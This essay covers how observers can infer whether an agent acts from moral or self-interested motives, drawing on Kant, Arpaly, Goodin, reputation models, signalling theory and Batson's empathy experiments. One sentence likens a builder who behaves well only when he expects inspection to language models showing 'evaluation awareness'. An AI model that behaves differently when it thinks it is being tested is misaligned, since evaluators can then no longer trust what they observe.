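# How to Tell Whether an Agent Acted from Moral Motives: Conduct, Self-Report and Self-Deception

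## What a moral motive is, and why observers have to infer it

A moral motive is a wish to do what is right, or a wish for another person's good, held as an end and not as a means to one's own advantage. A self-interested motive is a wish for one's own advantage, such as money, reputation, or relief from guilt or distress. The two often lead to the same act, and then an observer cannot tell from the act which motive was behind it. Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with a shopkeeper. Velleman's version, in *Reading Kant's Groundwork*, has two shopkeepers. Both give correct change, one because he wants to attract more customers and the other, who would like to cheat his customers, only because cheating is wrong.

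In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a prudent merchant who charges everyone the same price, so that a child pays what an adult pays. Kant accepts that this man serves people honestly, but denies that this is enough reason to believe he acts on principle, because where trade is brisk "his advantage required it". Kant then declares that the merchant acted from self-interest alone, which he can do because he invented the merchant. A real customer has only the prices to go on, and she knows that both a principled merchant and a shrewd one would charge fair prices.

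### Action, intention, motive and character

The shopkeeper's action, intention, motive and character are easy to confuse. His action is what he does, which is to hand over four coins. His intention is the plan behind the action; he means to give the right amount and has not miscounted. His motive is what he wants from it, which might be a loyal customer or fair treatment for the person in front of him. His character is the lasting pattern in his motives and conduct, such as honesty.

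A bystander can see an action but has to infer the intention and motive behind it. The intention is usually easy to infer, since people rarely count out exact change by accident. But a shopkeeper can intend to give exact change with or without a moral motive, so knowing that he meant to do it does not establish why. His motive on one occasion does not establish his character either, since a habitual cheat may take pity on one customer and go back to cheating the next.

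One motive can also depend on another. An instrumental goal is something a person wants because it leads to something else, and an ultimate goal is something he wants for itself. The first shopkeeper really does want his customer to get the right change, but he wants it because he wants her back next week. So even when an observer has established that an agent wanted a good result for somebody, the observer still needs to know what the agent's ultimate goal was.

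Psychological egoism, as May (2011) defines it in *Psychological Egoism*, is the thesis that people are ultimately motivated only by what they perceive as their own interest. May gives the case of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. An egoist can admit that Pam wanted Jim to live, but will add that she wanted this for the sake of some benefit to herself, perhaps escaping a lifetime of guilt, whether or not she is aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Altruism* distinguishes this strong thesis from the weaker claims that self-interest is always among a person's motives and that nobody knowingly makes himself worse off for someone else's sake. Only the strong thesis rules out moral motives altogether, so if it were true, there would be no point in looking for evidence of them in any particular agent.

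Some egoists argue, without appealing to experiments, that every desire works like hunger. A hungry person wants food for the satisfaction of having eaten, and someone who gives a present wants the satisfaction of seeing it please. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism gives the counterexample of a parent who sets money aside so that her children will prosper long after she is dead. She will not be there to enjoy it, and since she cannot know whether the plan will work, she gets little satisfaction now. The example defeats the claim that all desires must be like hunger, but finding out how many are requires experiments. Egoism would gain support from evidence that concern for others soon fades once it stops serving one's own welfare. According to the entry, that evidence has not appeared, and the psychologist Daniel Batson's experiments on empathy and helping count, if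 anything, against egoism.

### Moral worth

One reason to care about the shopkeeper's motive, even if the change is correct, is to know how much credit the shopkeeper deserves. Arpaly's *Moral Worth* defines the moral worth of an action as the extent to which the agent deserves praise or blame for it, and distinguishes this from whether the action is right. If two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant told her to, the gifts are equally desirable, but the donors do not deserve equal praise. Kantians are not the only ones who make this distinction. Arpaly points out that John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought motives irrelevant to whether an act is right but very relevant to "the worth of the agent".

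Philosophers broadly agree that an act has moral worth only if the agent does the right thing for the right reason, but they disagree about what the right reason is. Kant thought it was duty itself, and said that a man who helps others because he enjoys their happiness deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive* (Isserow, 2022) sets out the best-known difficulty for this view, which comes from Bernard Williams. A husband who can save either his drowning wife or a stranger seems worse if he first checks that morality permits him to choose his wife.

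Arpaly proposes instead that the agent must respond to whatever makes the act right, but need not think of it as right. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. If he refrains from turning Jim in because he has come to see Jim as a person, Arpaly thinks he deserves praise. In her opposite case, an extremist named Ron would like to kill Tamara and refrains only because he thinks it wrong to kill a fellow Jew, though not wrong to kill people in general. Ron sincerely wants to do the right thing, so he has a moral motive by the definition above. But on Arpaly's account he gets no credit, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong.

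Telling morality from advantage doesn't require settling this dispute. On both accounts, the profit-minded shopkeeper lacks a moral motive, and for this purpose duty and direct concern for others both count as moral rather than self-interested.

### Mixed motives and the missing selfish reason

Each shopkeeper so far has had one motive, but most people have several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who slows down where children are playing because she cares about them and because she could be punished for reckless driving. Her caution is both altruistic and self-interested. Altruism also doesn't require sacrifice. A man too ill to use his theatre ticket loses nothing by ringing the box office so that someone else can have it, yet he may do so purely for that person's sake.

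Suppose someone never does anything unless it is best for himself, but is also glad each time of the good it does others. It follows that he has moral motives throughout, yet whenever one option is clearly best for him, he will choose as an egoist would. His choices can differ from an egoist's only when two options are equally good for him, as with the theatre ticket.

The usual way to analyze mixed motives is to ask what the agent would have done without the selfish reason. Isserow credits one version of this test to Richard Henson, who held that an act done from several motives can have moral worth if duty alone would have been enough to produce it. The question has four possible answers for a shopkeeper who feels the ordinary temptation to keep a coin but has both a conscience and a reputation to protect.

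| What would have outweighed the temptation | What he does once honesty no longer pays |
|---|---|
| Conscience alone, and reputation alone | Still gives correct change |
| Conscience alone, but not reputation alone | Still gives correct change |
| Reputation alone, but not conscience alone | Keeps the coin |
| Only the two together | Keeps the coin |

The man in the last row fails the test even though he has a moral motive, and that motive made a difference to what he did while honesty was to his advantage. The test detects only a moral motive strong enough to produce the action on its own, so failing it does not prove that a person had no moral motive.

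Barbara Herman objects to Henson that even an agent who passes this test may be acting rightly by luck. Someone moved by both duty and sympathy does well when the two agree, but the same motives may lead her wrong when sympathy favours the wrong course. Similarly, someone whose conscience resists the temptation of one coin may give in to the temptation of a thousand. Removing the selfish reason for honesty is a different test from adding a large selfish reason for dishonesty, and an agent can pass one and fail the other.

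When an organisation acts, it is not obvious whose motive is in question. In *The State as a Moral Agent*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that a body with a settled procedure for making decisions can hold goals and act on them, and is therefore an agent. He writes mainly about the state but extends the point to corporations, clubs and churches, and he leaves open whether an organisation's responsibilities reduce to those of its members. The members may well have joined in the same decision for different reasons. Goodin observes elsewhere that vague statements of common purpose help hold such alliances together, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a company's motive from its announcements.

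### What counts as evidence

An agent is opaque if observers cannot examine his motives directly and have to infer them from his conduct and testimony. Other people are opaque in this sense, and Kant doubted that we see even our own motives clearly. We can measure how useful a clue is by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the clue is if the agent has a moral motive than if he has only a self-interested one. If the ratio is one, the clue does not help us tell which is the case, however admirable the conduct.

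Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose that in busy shops, 99 in 100 shopkeepers with a moral motive give correct change, as do 98 in 100 with only a self-interested one. The ratio of these rates is barely above one. If the customer is a tourist who cannot tell the coins apart and will never come back, suppose that 95 in 100 of the moral shopkeepers treat him honestly and 40 in 100 of the others do. The ratio is then about 2.4, so honest treatment is real evidence of a moral motive, but an observer's conclusion should also depend on her earlier estimate. If she thought that one shopkeeper in ten had a moral motive, seeing the tourist treated honestly should raise her estimate for that shopkeeper to roughly one in five.

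Observers can look for evidence that is more likely if the motive was moral than if it was selfish. They can use theory to identify acts that a self-interested agent would lose too much by imitating. Experimenters can remove the selfish reason to help and see who still helps. A record of conduct over years may include occasions when honesty went against the agent's interests. Testimony from the agent and people who know him is also evidence, but its strength depends on how likely a self-interested agent would be to give, or inspire, the same account.

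### Goodin's objection

In *Do Motives Matter?*, Goodin argues that most attempts to tell motives apart are a mistake. His example is Desmond Tutu, the South African bishop, travelling to Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize. The prize brought Tutu honour and money, but also a platform from which to attack apartheid. Goodin says it does not matter which was his real motive, because he wanted to make the trip either way. Tutu had more than enough reasons to go, and to decide, he needed to know only that together they outweighed the reasons for staying, not how much each one weighed.

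Goodin thinks this is the normal case. People mostly act on general rules, and a rule usually has more reasons behind it than any single act does. The institutions of a well-ordered society also encourage people to behave decently by making it in their interest, which makes it hard to tell why they do it.

Goodin adds that an agent who examines his motives in such a case has nothing to check the answer against. The agent would have done the same thing whatever he concludes, so he is free to "cook the books", against himself as easily as in his own favour. Demanding pure motives can also do harm. Some people will do the right thing only if nobody makes them declare why, and a coalition behind a good law may fall apart if its members have to agree on a reason. Goodin thinks moralists should copy the way American courts treat government policies. Evidence of a discriminatory purpose shifts the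 burden of proof to the agency, and the court lets the policy stand if the agency can show that it serves some other legitimate purpose.

This advice is hard to fault when it concerns a single finished act. We don't need to know Tutu's motive to decide whether to be glad that he went to Oslo. But observers usually ask about motives because they have to deal with the agent again, and next time different motives may lead to different acts. Goodin's essay opens with critics who want to know whether a government sends grain to starving people out of concern for them or to clear a surplus from its domestic market. The grain arrives in either case while there is a surplus, but whether it keeps arriving after a poor harvest at home depends on the government's motive. Kant makes the same point about truthfulness when he observes that a person who keeps his promises only from prudence will sometimes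 find it very advantageous to break one.

Goodin grants much of this. He says that other people, far more than the agent, need to know the agent's motives to predict his conduct, and that anyone who wants to find out what moves a person should look at cases where the person's reasons would lead to different actions. Such cases are rare, as he stresses, but they matter because someone who lends money or hands over authority relies on what the agent will do in them, and has to decide whether to trust him before they arise.

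We ask about motives to judge whether someone deserves moral credit, as well as to predict conduct. Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand ensures that the pursuit of profit always leads to right action. People there could trust a grocer's prices without knowing his motives, but she holds that the profit-seeking grocer would still deserve no moral credit for them.

Goodin also notes that some people are generous only towards those they believe to be generous. A self-interested agent who deals with them gains by appearing more altruistic than he is, or at least by keeping his motives vague enough for others to read them kindly. This makes his motives harder to infer, especially since he has most reason to mislead the people who must rely on him and to whom his motives matter most.

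## What conduct can reveal in theory

An observer who sees the same agent many times can combine the likelihood ratios of her observations. Suppose a builder makes some promises that are public, such as turning up on Monday, where the customer will notice at once if he breaks them. He makes others about work that nobody will see, such as the insulation behind a plastered wall. The observer starts with a probability of 0.30 that the builder has a moral motive for keeping his word. Suppose also that a builder with a moral motive keeps 95 per cent of both kinds of promise, while a selfish builder keeps 90 per cent of the public ones and 20 per cent of the hidden ones.

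The observer's starting odds in favour of a moral motive are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.429. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, she multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of what she learns. Odds of x correspond to a probability of x/(1 + x).

For one promise kept in public, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, barely above one. For ten, it is 0.95/0.90 raised to the tenth power, or about 1.717, which raises the odds to 0.736 and the probability to only about 0.42. But if a plumber opens the wall a year later and finds the insulation in place, that single kept promise has a ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and raises the probability to about 0.67.

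| What the observer learns | Chance if moral | Chance if selfish | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten promises kept in public | 0.599 | 0.349 | 1.717 | 0.736 | 0.42 |
| One promise kept unwatched | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 2.036 | 0.67 |
| One promise kept when the builder suspects a test | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.727 | 0.740 | 0.43 |
| One promise broken in public | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.18 |
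| One promise broken unwatched | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.03 |

The observer would need to see 29 promises kept in public to learn as much as she does from the one behind the plaster.

In the third row, the builder thinks there is an even chance that the customer will send an inspector to open the wall. If he behaves half the time as though someone were watching, he keeps the promise 55 per cent of the time, the average of 90 and 20. Finding the insulation then raises the probability only to about 0.43. The inspector need not exist, because the builder acts on what he believes. The 55 per cent figure may also be too low. A selfish builder with a lot of business to lose might be as careful at a one-in-ten chance of inspection as he is in public, and then the insulation would be hardly any evidence at all. Researchers who test language models face the same difficulty, which they call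 evaluation awareness.

Multiplying the ratios for ten promises assumes that, once we know which sort of builder he is, whether he keeps one promise doesn't help predict whether he keeps another. This is often false. Suppose that 90 in 100 selfish builders always keep their public promises and the other ten never do, while 95 in 100 moral builders always keep theirs and the other five never do. Then the second kept promise adds no evidence to the first, and after ten kept promises the probability that he is moral is still only about 0.31.

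One promise broken in public halves the odds that the builder is moral, which more than cancels the effect of the ten he kept. This result depends on a moral builder failing only one time in 20. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) analyze an agent who announces what he will do before he is sure he can do it. They find that his reputation may get worse on average even if he keeps his word whenever he can. An observer who wants to learn about motives from broken promises therefore needs to know whether the agent could have kept them.

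### Reputation and the last round

The example assumed that a selfish builder behaves well in public. Economists have used models of reputation to work out why he would, and for how long. They started from a puzzle that Reinhard Selten posed about a chain store with branches in several towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival enters, the chain can give in and share the market, or start a price war that costs them both money. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it will give in, and the rival will enter. The rival in the town before knows that a price war there could not affect the outcome in the last one, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first, even though the chain would seem to gain by fighting early to scare off later rivals.

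Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a small doubt is enough to change this. Suppose the rivals think there is a slight chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that its owner would rather fight a price war than give in. The owner of a "weak" chain, who dislikes price wars, will fight early rivals anyway, because giving in once would prove that the chain is weak and invite the other rivals in. Since both sorts of owner would fight, the likelihood ratio of an early fight is one.

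In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, the rivals start with a probability of 1/10 that the chain is strong, and a rival enters only if it puts the chance of a price war below 1/2. While more than four towns remain, a weak chain would certainly fight, so no rival enters. In the third town from the end, a rival enters and a weak chain fights with probability 1/3. A fight there is three times as likely from a strong chain as from a weak one, so it raises the probability that the chain is strong from 1/10 to 1/4. A fight in the next town would raise it to 1/2. In the last town a weak chain always gives in, so a fight there proves that the chain is strong. Even if the initial probability is only 1/1000, the rivals stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

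The chain's reputation is for toughness, but the same reasoning applies to a reputation for decency. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) considers two players who can each gain by cheating in any one round, though both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The first player suspects that the second may be playing Tit-for-Tat, which means cooperating first and then copying whatever the partner did last. If the second player is in fact selfish, he will still act like a Tit-for-Tat player until near the end, and until then the first player "infers nothing" from his good behaviour. The maximum number of rounds in which anyone cheats depends on the payoffs and the strength of the initial suspicion, but not on the length of the game. A longer relationship therefore mainly adds rounds of good conduct that carry no information.

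Kreps and colleagues also show that a player who knows his partner is selfish may pretend to be fooled, because he profits from the cooperation too. So we can't infer from a long and friendly partnership that the partners believe in each other's good motives, let alone that they have them. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this reputation model in an experiment and report that it predicts behaviour well.

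An agent who behaves well to gain trust may betray it before the relationship ends. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person can show that he is reliable only through his actions, so he has an incentive to build credibility by giving accurate information or useful service. Sobel also describes when he benefits from exploiting that credibility. For example, an adviser might give sound advice on small investments for years and then mislead his client about a large one. He doesn't have to wait for the last round if he would gain more from one betrayal than from keeping the client's trust.

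Theory makes its clearest prediction about the last round of a repeated game. A selfish agent with nothing to gain from future trust will take whatever he can get, so good conduct at that point is strong evidence that something other than self-interest moves him. This is why researchers study officeholders in their final term. The agent must know that the round is the last, because selfish players can keep cooperating forever in a game without a known end. He must also have no other audience. The chain store faces a different rival in each town, but its reputation carries over because later rivals can see what happened to earlier ones. Similarly, a retiring builder's last job is not a last round in the relevant sense if his son is taking over the firm, or if he expects anyone whose opinion he cares about to study how he did it.

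Decent behaviour in a true last round rules out reputation as the whole explanation, but it does not prove that the motive was moral. The strong chain fights in the last town because its owner likes price wars, and the Tit-for-Tat player cooperates because he has no other strategy. An agent who behaves decently may care about the other person or may want to avoid feeling guilty.

While an agent can still gain from being trusted, good conduct may show only that he is patient. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, describe a population whose members all pursue their own payoffs. They differ only in their discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much they value a future payoff compared with an immediate one. Each member first decides whether to contribute to a common project, and then others decide whether to trust him.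 In the paper's illustrations, contributing normally lowers a member's payoff by 0.5, returning a favour lowers it by 1, and receiving one raises it by 2. If people trust only those who contribute and accept no excuses, anyone with a discount factor of at least 0.25 contributes in normal times, but only those at 0.5 or above return favours. Someone at 0.4 contributes, wins people's trust and then cheats them. Someone above about 0.67 contributes even in hardship, when doing so lowers his payoff by 2 and brings the others only 0.75. That would look like devotion, but he does it only to gain from being trusted later.

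Lie-Panis and colleagues compare this strict rule with a flexible one that excuses people who seem to be in hardship. The flexible rule lets some selfish people avoid contributing by faking hardship, since observers cannot always tell real hardship from false. But it can also make a contribution better evidence that someone will later return a favour. Suppose that a quarter of false excuses succeed and that patience is spread evenly over the population. Under the flexible rule, three quarters of those who contribute in normal times will later return a favour, compared with two thirds under the strict rule. The share is lower under the strict rule because it persuades more people to contribute, and the extra contributors will cheat later.

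### Costly signals

A sacrifice can distinguish a moral agent from a selfish one only if it is harder for the selfish one to bear, given what he expects to get in return. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) states the general condition that sending a signal must be worthwhile for honest senders but not for dishonest ones. That can happen because honest senders lose less by signalling or because they gain more. A good fighter risks less by picking a fight than a poor one does, and a hungry chick gains more by begging than one that has just eaten.

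Suppose the builder gives £1,000 to the village school, hoping that a customer will hear of it and hire him. A moral builder cares about the children and would have paid £600 to see the school get the money, so his net cost is £400. He would make £700 from the contract. A selfish builder would make £900 from the same contract, because he would leave out the insulation, but the gift costs him the full £1,000. Only the moral builder gains by giving, so the customer can rely on the signal. If the contract were large enough for a selfish builder to make £1,500, he would give too, and the gift would no longer be evidence that the builder is moral, even though it would still cost £1,000. Barclay and colleagues likewise find that signals have to cost more when senders have more to gain by betraying trust.

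Some economists have suggested that emotions can serve the same purpose as money. On this view, sympathy and gratitude move people to be generous and also show in their faces, and these expressions are reliable because they are hard to fake. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* describes the underlying problem that cheats benefit if they learn to send any signal cooperators use to recognise one another. The signal is useful only while selfish people find it harder to send than cooperators do.

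A reliable signal can indicate something other than a moral motive. Barclay and colleagues explain apologies, courtship gifts and religious rituals that require sacrifice as ways of showing that one intends to stay. The sacrifice is worthwhile for anyone who expects to enjoy the benefits of a long relationship, including a purely self-interested person, but not for someone who plans to leave next month.

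Barclay and colleagues model what they call a stake in another's welfare. If one person values another half as much as herself, she will help whenever the other gains more than twice what she loses, so an observer can estimate how much she cares from how much she will give up to help. Among the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert, the better hunters give away a larger proportion of their catch, and the women who share most generously tend to hunt with one another. Barclay and colleagues suggest that a hunter's sharing shows how much she values the people around her. But she may value them because she needs them to mind her children and keep the group together. Her sacrifice is then good evidence that they can trust her, but it doesn't show whether she wants their good for its own sake.

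### Cooperating without looking

People often judge a helper by how he decided as well as by what he did. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) explain this with what they call the envelope game.

In each round, Player 1 receives an envelope that contains the size of her temptation to cheat. The temptation is low, L, with probability p and high, H, with probability 1 − p. She chooses whether to open the envelope, then cooperates or cheats. Player 2 sees whether she looked and what she did, and decides whether to end the relationship. If he continues, there is another round with probability w. If Player 1 cooperates, she gets a and he gets b, both positive. If she cheats, she gets L or H, both greater than a, and he gets d, which is negative. Hoffman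 and colleagues assume that pb + (1 − p)d is below zero, so Player 2 would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

Suppose Player 2 will leave if she ever looks. Then cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, if

a/(1 − w) ≥ pL + (1 − p)H.

The left side is what Player 1 can expect from a lasting relationship, and the right side is the average temptation. If Player 2 tolerates looking and leaves only when Player 1 cheats, the condition for Player 1 to always cooperate becomes a/(1 − w) ≥ H. The relationship must be worth at least as much to her as the largest temptation, because she will see that temptation when it arises.

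For instance, suppose a is 1 and w is 0.9, so the relationship is worth 10 to her. The temptation is 2 with probability 0.9 and 30 with probability 0.1, which averages 4.8. Since 10 is more than 4.8, she does best to leave the envelope shut and cooperate. But 10 is less than 30, so if she could look without losing her partner, she would cooperate until the temptation was 30 and then cheat. If Player 2 gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 20 when she cheats, he would lose an average of 1.1 per round with a partner who looks. He therefore has good reason to leave as soon as she opens an envelope, even if she then cooperates.

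Agreeing to help without asking how much work is involved can therefore be evidence of how someone will behave when helping demands a lot. The colleague who asks about the pages may be willing to read ten but not 200, while one who agrees without asking can't choose only the easy cases. Hoffman and colleagues credit the intuition to the biologist Robert Trivers, who wrote that we should distrust someone who makes up for a wrong out of calculation, because the same calculation may lead him to cheat when he is less likely to be caught. They add that calculation need not worry us in a business partner who would lose more from the end of the partnership than he could gain by cutting us out of a deal.

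How well conduct reveals motive depends on how much of the decision an observer can see. Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can look without others noticing, because people who deliberate take longer, ask questions and sometimes blush. This is plausible for a friend who has to answer on the spot, but much less so for a firm, which can work out privately what a promise will cost and then announce the promise as a matter of principle.

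A quick yes may also come from thoughtlessness. Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum, in *Moral character evaluation*, compare judging character to judging a car, where a sudden stop shows that the brakes are good only if somebody pressed the pedal. If it never occurred to the colleague that proofreading takes time, his failure to ask how much time does not show that he would be willing to proofread a long paper. It also matters whether an agent ignores the consequences for himself or for others. Hoffman and colleagues note that we want politicians to think hard about how many people will die in a war, but not about how the war will affect their own chances of re-election.

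A more serious difficulty is that a selfish agent may gain by becoming uncalculating. Player 1 in the envelope game cares only about her own payoff, and she leaves the envelope shut because that earns her 10 instead of 4.8. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) found that people were less likely to work out the cost of helping when they knew they were being observed. So some people avoid calculating for the sake of their reputation, and an observer who sees a generous act done without hesitation cannot rule out a selfish reason for the lack of hesitation.

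Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless think that their model shows how "authentic altruism" is possible. They argue that learned or evolved emotions and convictions, rather than a conscious decision, mostly keep people from looking. In their simulations, strategies that earn more become more common, and under suitable payoffs the population of first players settles on cooperating without looking. Someone who thinks only of the good she does for others may win enough trust to outweigh the risk of an occasional disaster, such as a martyr's death.

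This claim is about why the disposition spread, and it doesn't settle what a person who has it wants. Natural selection may have favoured parents who love their children because those children were more likely to survive, but it doesn't follow that parents love their children in order to spread their genes. Similarly, uncalculating people may exist because of trust, although such a person never thinks of it. She has a moral motive if she wants the other person's good for itself, however she came to want it, but someone who keeps the envelope shut as a tactic doesn't have a moral motive.

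Checking whether an agent starts calculating once nobody can tell should expose a tactician, but it is less decisive when the agent behaves well out of habit. Hoffman and colleagues extend their game so that looking also tells Player 1 how likely the relationship is to continue. They suggest that people may have learned not to consider who is watching, so that others can rely on them even when nobody is. A builder with that habit will insulate a wall properly without asking whether anyone will open it. For a customer who only wants a warm house, this is as good as a moral motive while the habit lasts. Whether the builder deserves moral credit depends on what he is trying to achieve when he insulates the wall.

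### The claim that every act is selfish

Some people would say that none of this can matter, because every act is selfish. They argue that a person does whatever he does because he wants to, so he is always satisfying his own desire. If the builder puts the insulation in, he wanted to keep his word, and if he leaves it out, he wanted the money. The same holds if he works for nothing, or dies pulling a customer out of a fire.

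The claim that every act is selfish is compatible with every possible observation, including anything the plumber could find in the wall, so no evidence can count for or against it. In the calculation at the start of this section, the insulation was evidence about the builder's motive because a selfish builder kept unwatched promises 20 per cent of the time. Someone who calls every act selfish cannot give such a figure, because on his view the builder is selfish whether he keeps the promise or breaks it.

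The argument is appealing because it doesn't distinguish whose desire it is from what the desire is for. The builder acts only on his own desires, but he may desire a warm house for someone else. If we call any act that comes from the agent's own desires "selfish", then all acts are selfish by definition. We would still have to find out whether the builder wants his customers to be warm or wants their money, because these motives will lead him to build different walls when nobody is looking.

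Egoism becomes an empirical claim again when the egoist says which benefit the agent was after. Hoffman and colleagues list candidates such as a good reputation, a favour in return, the pleasure of giving and the avoidance of guilt. Each implies a prediction. If a woman helps a stranger only to avoid feeling guilty, she should stop helping when she has an easier way to avoid guilt, which an experimenter can provide. If she still helps, the egoist can fairly suggest another benefit, as long as he also says what would show that she was not after that one.

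## Experiments that take away the selfish reason for acting well

Daniel Batson has tested a series of selfish explanations of helping in this way. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain the method with a story about two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to Frank, who is homely but rich. Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. He can't tell, because she would behave the same way in either case. Then Suzie finds that her father has sent her two tickets to the concert. If she now walks coolly past Frank to invite John, Frank can conclude that she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

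The same reasoning applies to helping. Suppose a woman's help has two results: another person stops suffering, and she stops feeling upset at the sight. Watching her help doesn't show which result she wanted for its own sake. The experimenter then lets her leave the room, which is easier than helping and will end her own upset but not the other person's suffering. If her ultimate goal was to stop feeling upset, she will leave. If she stays and helps, that was not her ultimate goal, or at least not her only one.

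For this to work, she has to believe that leaving will make her feel better, and leaving has to be easier for her than helping. Ruling out one selfish goal doesn't rule out the others, so Batson and Shaw say that researchers must begin by working out which goals the act might serve, though they can't test for any they haven't thought of.

Batson and Shaw define altruism as motivation with the ultimate goal of increasing another's welfare. This is narrower than moral motivation, because someone who helps only to uphold a principle of justice is neither altruistic nor egoistic on their definition. They also do not treat sacrifice as a mark of altruism, since some rewards grow with the sacrifice. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades may do so for the admiration that follows such a death.

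### The Elaine experiments

Batson's main claim, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, is that empathic concern produces altruistic motivation. Empathic concern is the sympathy, compassion or tenderness people feel towards someone in need. The obvious rival explanation is that people help to relieve their own distress at seeing someone suffer.

In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) tested the two explanations against each other. Forty-four women students each watched what they believed was live closed-circuit television of another student, Elaine, doing a memory task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was really an actor on videotape. After two trials she showed clear signs of suffering, and she said that a childhood accident with an electric fence had made her react badly to shocks. The experimenter then asked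 each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

The experimenters varied how easily a woman could leave and how much empathy she felt for Elaine. They had told some of the women that they would watch only the first two trials, so a woman who refused could leave, and had told the rest that they would have to watch the remaining trials too. To vary empathy, they showed each woman a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either much like her own or very different.

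In a second experiment, 48 women took a placebo pill. The experimenters told half of them that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so these women attributed their sympathy to the pill and thought their reaction to Elaine was mostly distress. The others expected the pill to make them uneasy, so they attributed their distress to it and thought their reaction to Elaine was mostly sympathy.

| Main reaction to Elaine | Took her place when escape was easy | Took her place when escape was difficult |
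|---|---|---|
| First experiment, little empathy | 18% | 64% |
| First experiment, more empathy | 91% | 82% |
| Second experiment, mostly distress | 33% | 75% |
| Second experiment, mostly empathy | 83% | 58% |

If everyone helps to end her own distress, easy escape should reduce helping in every group. It did among the women who felt little empathy or mostly distress. The women who felt more empathy helped at least as often when they could easily leave. Batson and colleagues inferred that escaping distress was the ultimate goal for many women in the first group, but not for those in the second.

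Each group had only 11 women in the first experiment and 12 in the second, so the 18 per cent figure represents two women. In the second experiment, the empathic women helped less often when they had to keep watching than when they could leave, which neither explanation predicts. But the difference is only three women and could easily be due to chance.

### More selfish reasons

A woman who leaves no longer has to watch Elaine, but she may still feel guilty or worry about what the experimenter thinks of her. Ordinary guilt would have led the women who felt less empathy to help too, but nine of those 11 refused when they could leave. To explain the results, an egoist therefore needs a selfish reason that empathy creates or strengthens, such as guilt or worry that is stronger in women who felt more empathy. Researchers tested several such reasons over the next three decades.

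| Selfish goal | How the experimenters changed the situation |
|---|---|
| Avoiding disapproval | Nobody would know if the participant refused |
| Avoiding guilt | The participant had a good excuse, such as learning that most other people had refused |
| Relieving one's own sadness | The participant expected something else to cheer her up soon |
| Enjoying the other person's relief | The participant knew she would never hear whether her help had worked |
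| Not having to think about the person | The participant expected to forget about her soon |

Fultz and colleagues (1986) ran the first of these tests. In one study they led students to believe that nobody, not even the person in need, would know if they declined to help. Students who reported more empathy still offered more help. In a second study they varied both empathy and the chance of being judged, and empathy again went with more helping, whether or not anyone would know. In Batson's interpretation, the tests of the other selfish goals had the same result.

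By 1997 even critics thought Batson had largely won the debate. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues concede this in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), then raise two objections.

Cialdini and colleagues object that Batson removed one selfish motive at a time. Suppose a student wants to avoid both guilt and disapproval, and either motive is enough to make her help. If the experimenter keeps her choice secret, she still helps to avoid guilt. If he gives her an excuse not to help but lets people watch, she still helps to avoid disapproval. She helps in both experiments without any altruistic motive. Different selfish motives may also matter in different situations, so even if sadness doesn't explain why people help with one kind of need, it may explain why they help with another. Cialdini and colleagues conclude that researchers should deal with several selfish motives in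 the same study.

### Helping someone who feels like part of oneself

Their other objection is that empathy may blur the boundary between self and other. Helpers who take someone's perspective, or feel close to her, may see part of themselves in her, which Cialdini and colleagues call oneness. They argue that if the boundary has blurred, so has the difference between selfish and selfless help. The objection applies directly to the first Elaine experiment, which used similarity to create empathy, because similarity may also create oneness.

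Cialdini and colleagues asked 90 students to think of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and to imagine that this person had just been evicted. The students chose among seven offers of help, from nothing to a rent-free home, then rated their empathic concern, distress and sadness. The researchers measured oneness by asking the students to choose from pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and to say how far they would use the word "we" to describe the relationship.

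Empathic concern predicted how much help a student would offer, even after the researchers controlled for distress and sadness. Once they also controlled for oneness, the coefficient for empathic concern dropped from 0.62 to 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Oneness alone accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in helping, and empathic concern alone for less than half of one per cent. Cialdini and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked 74 students about someone who had died and left two children without a home. They found it again with 263 students and three kinds of need, the least serious of which was needing help with a phone call.

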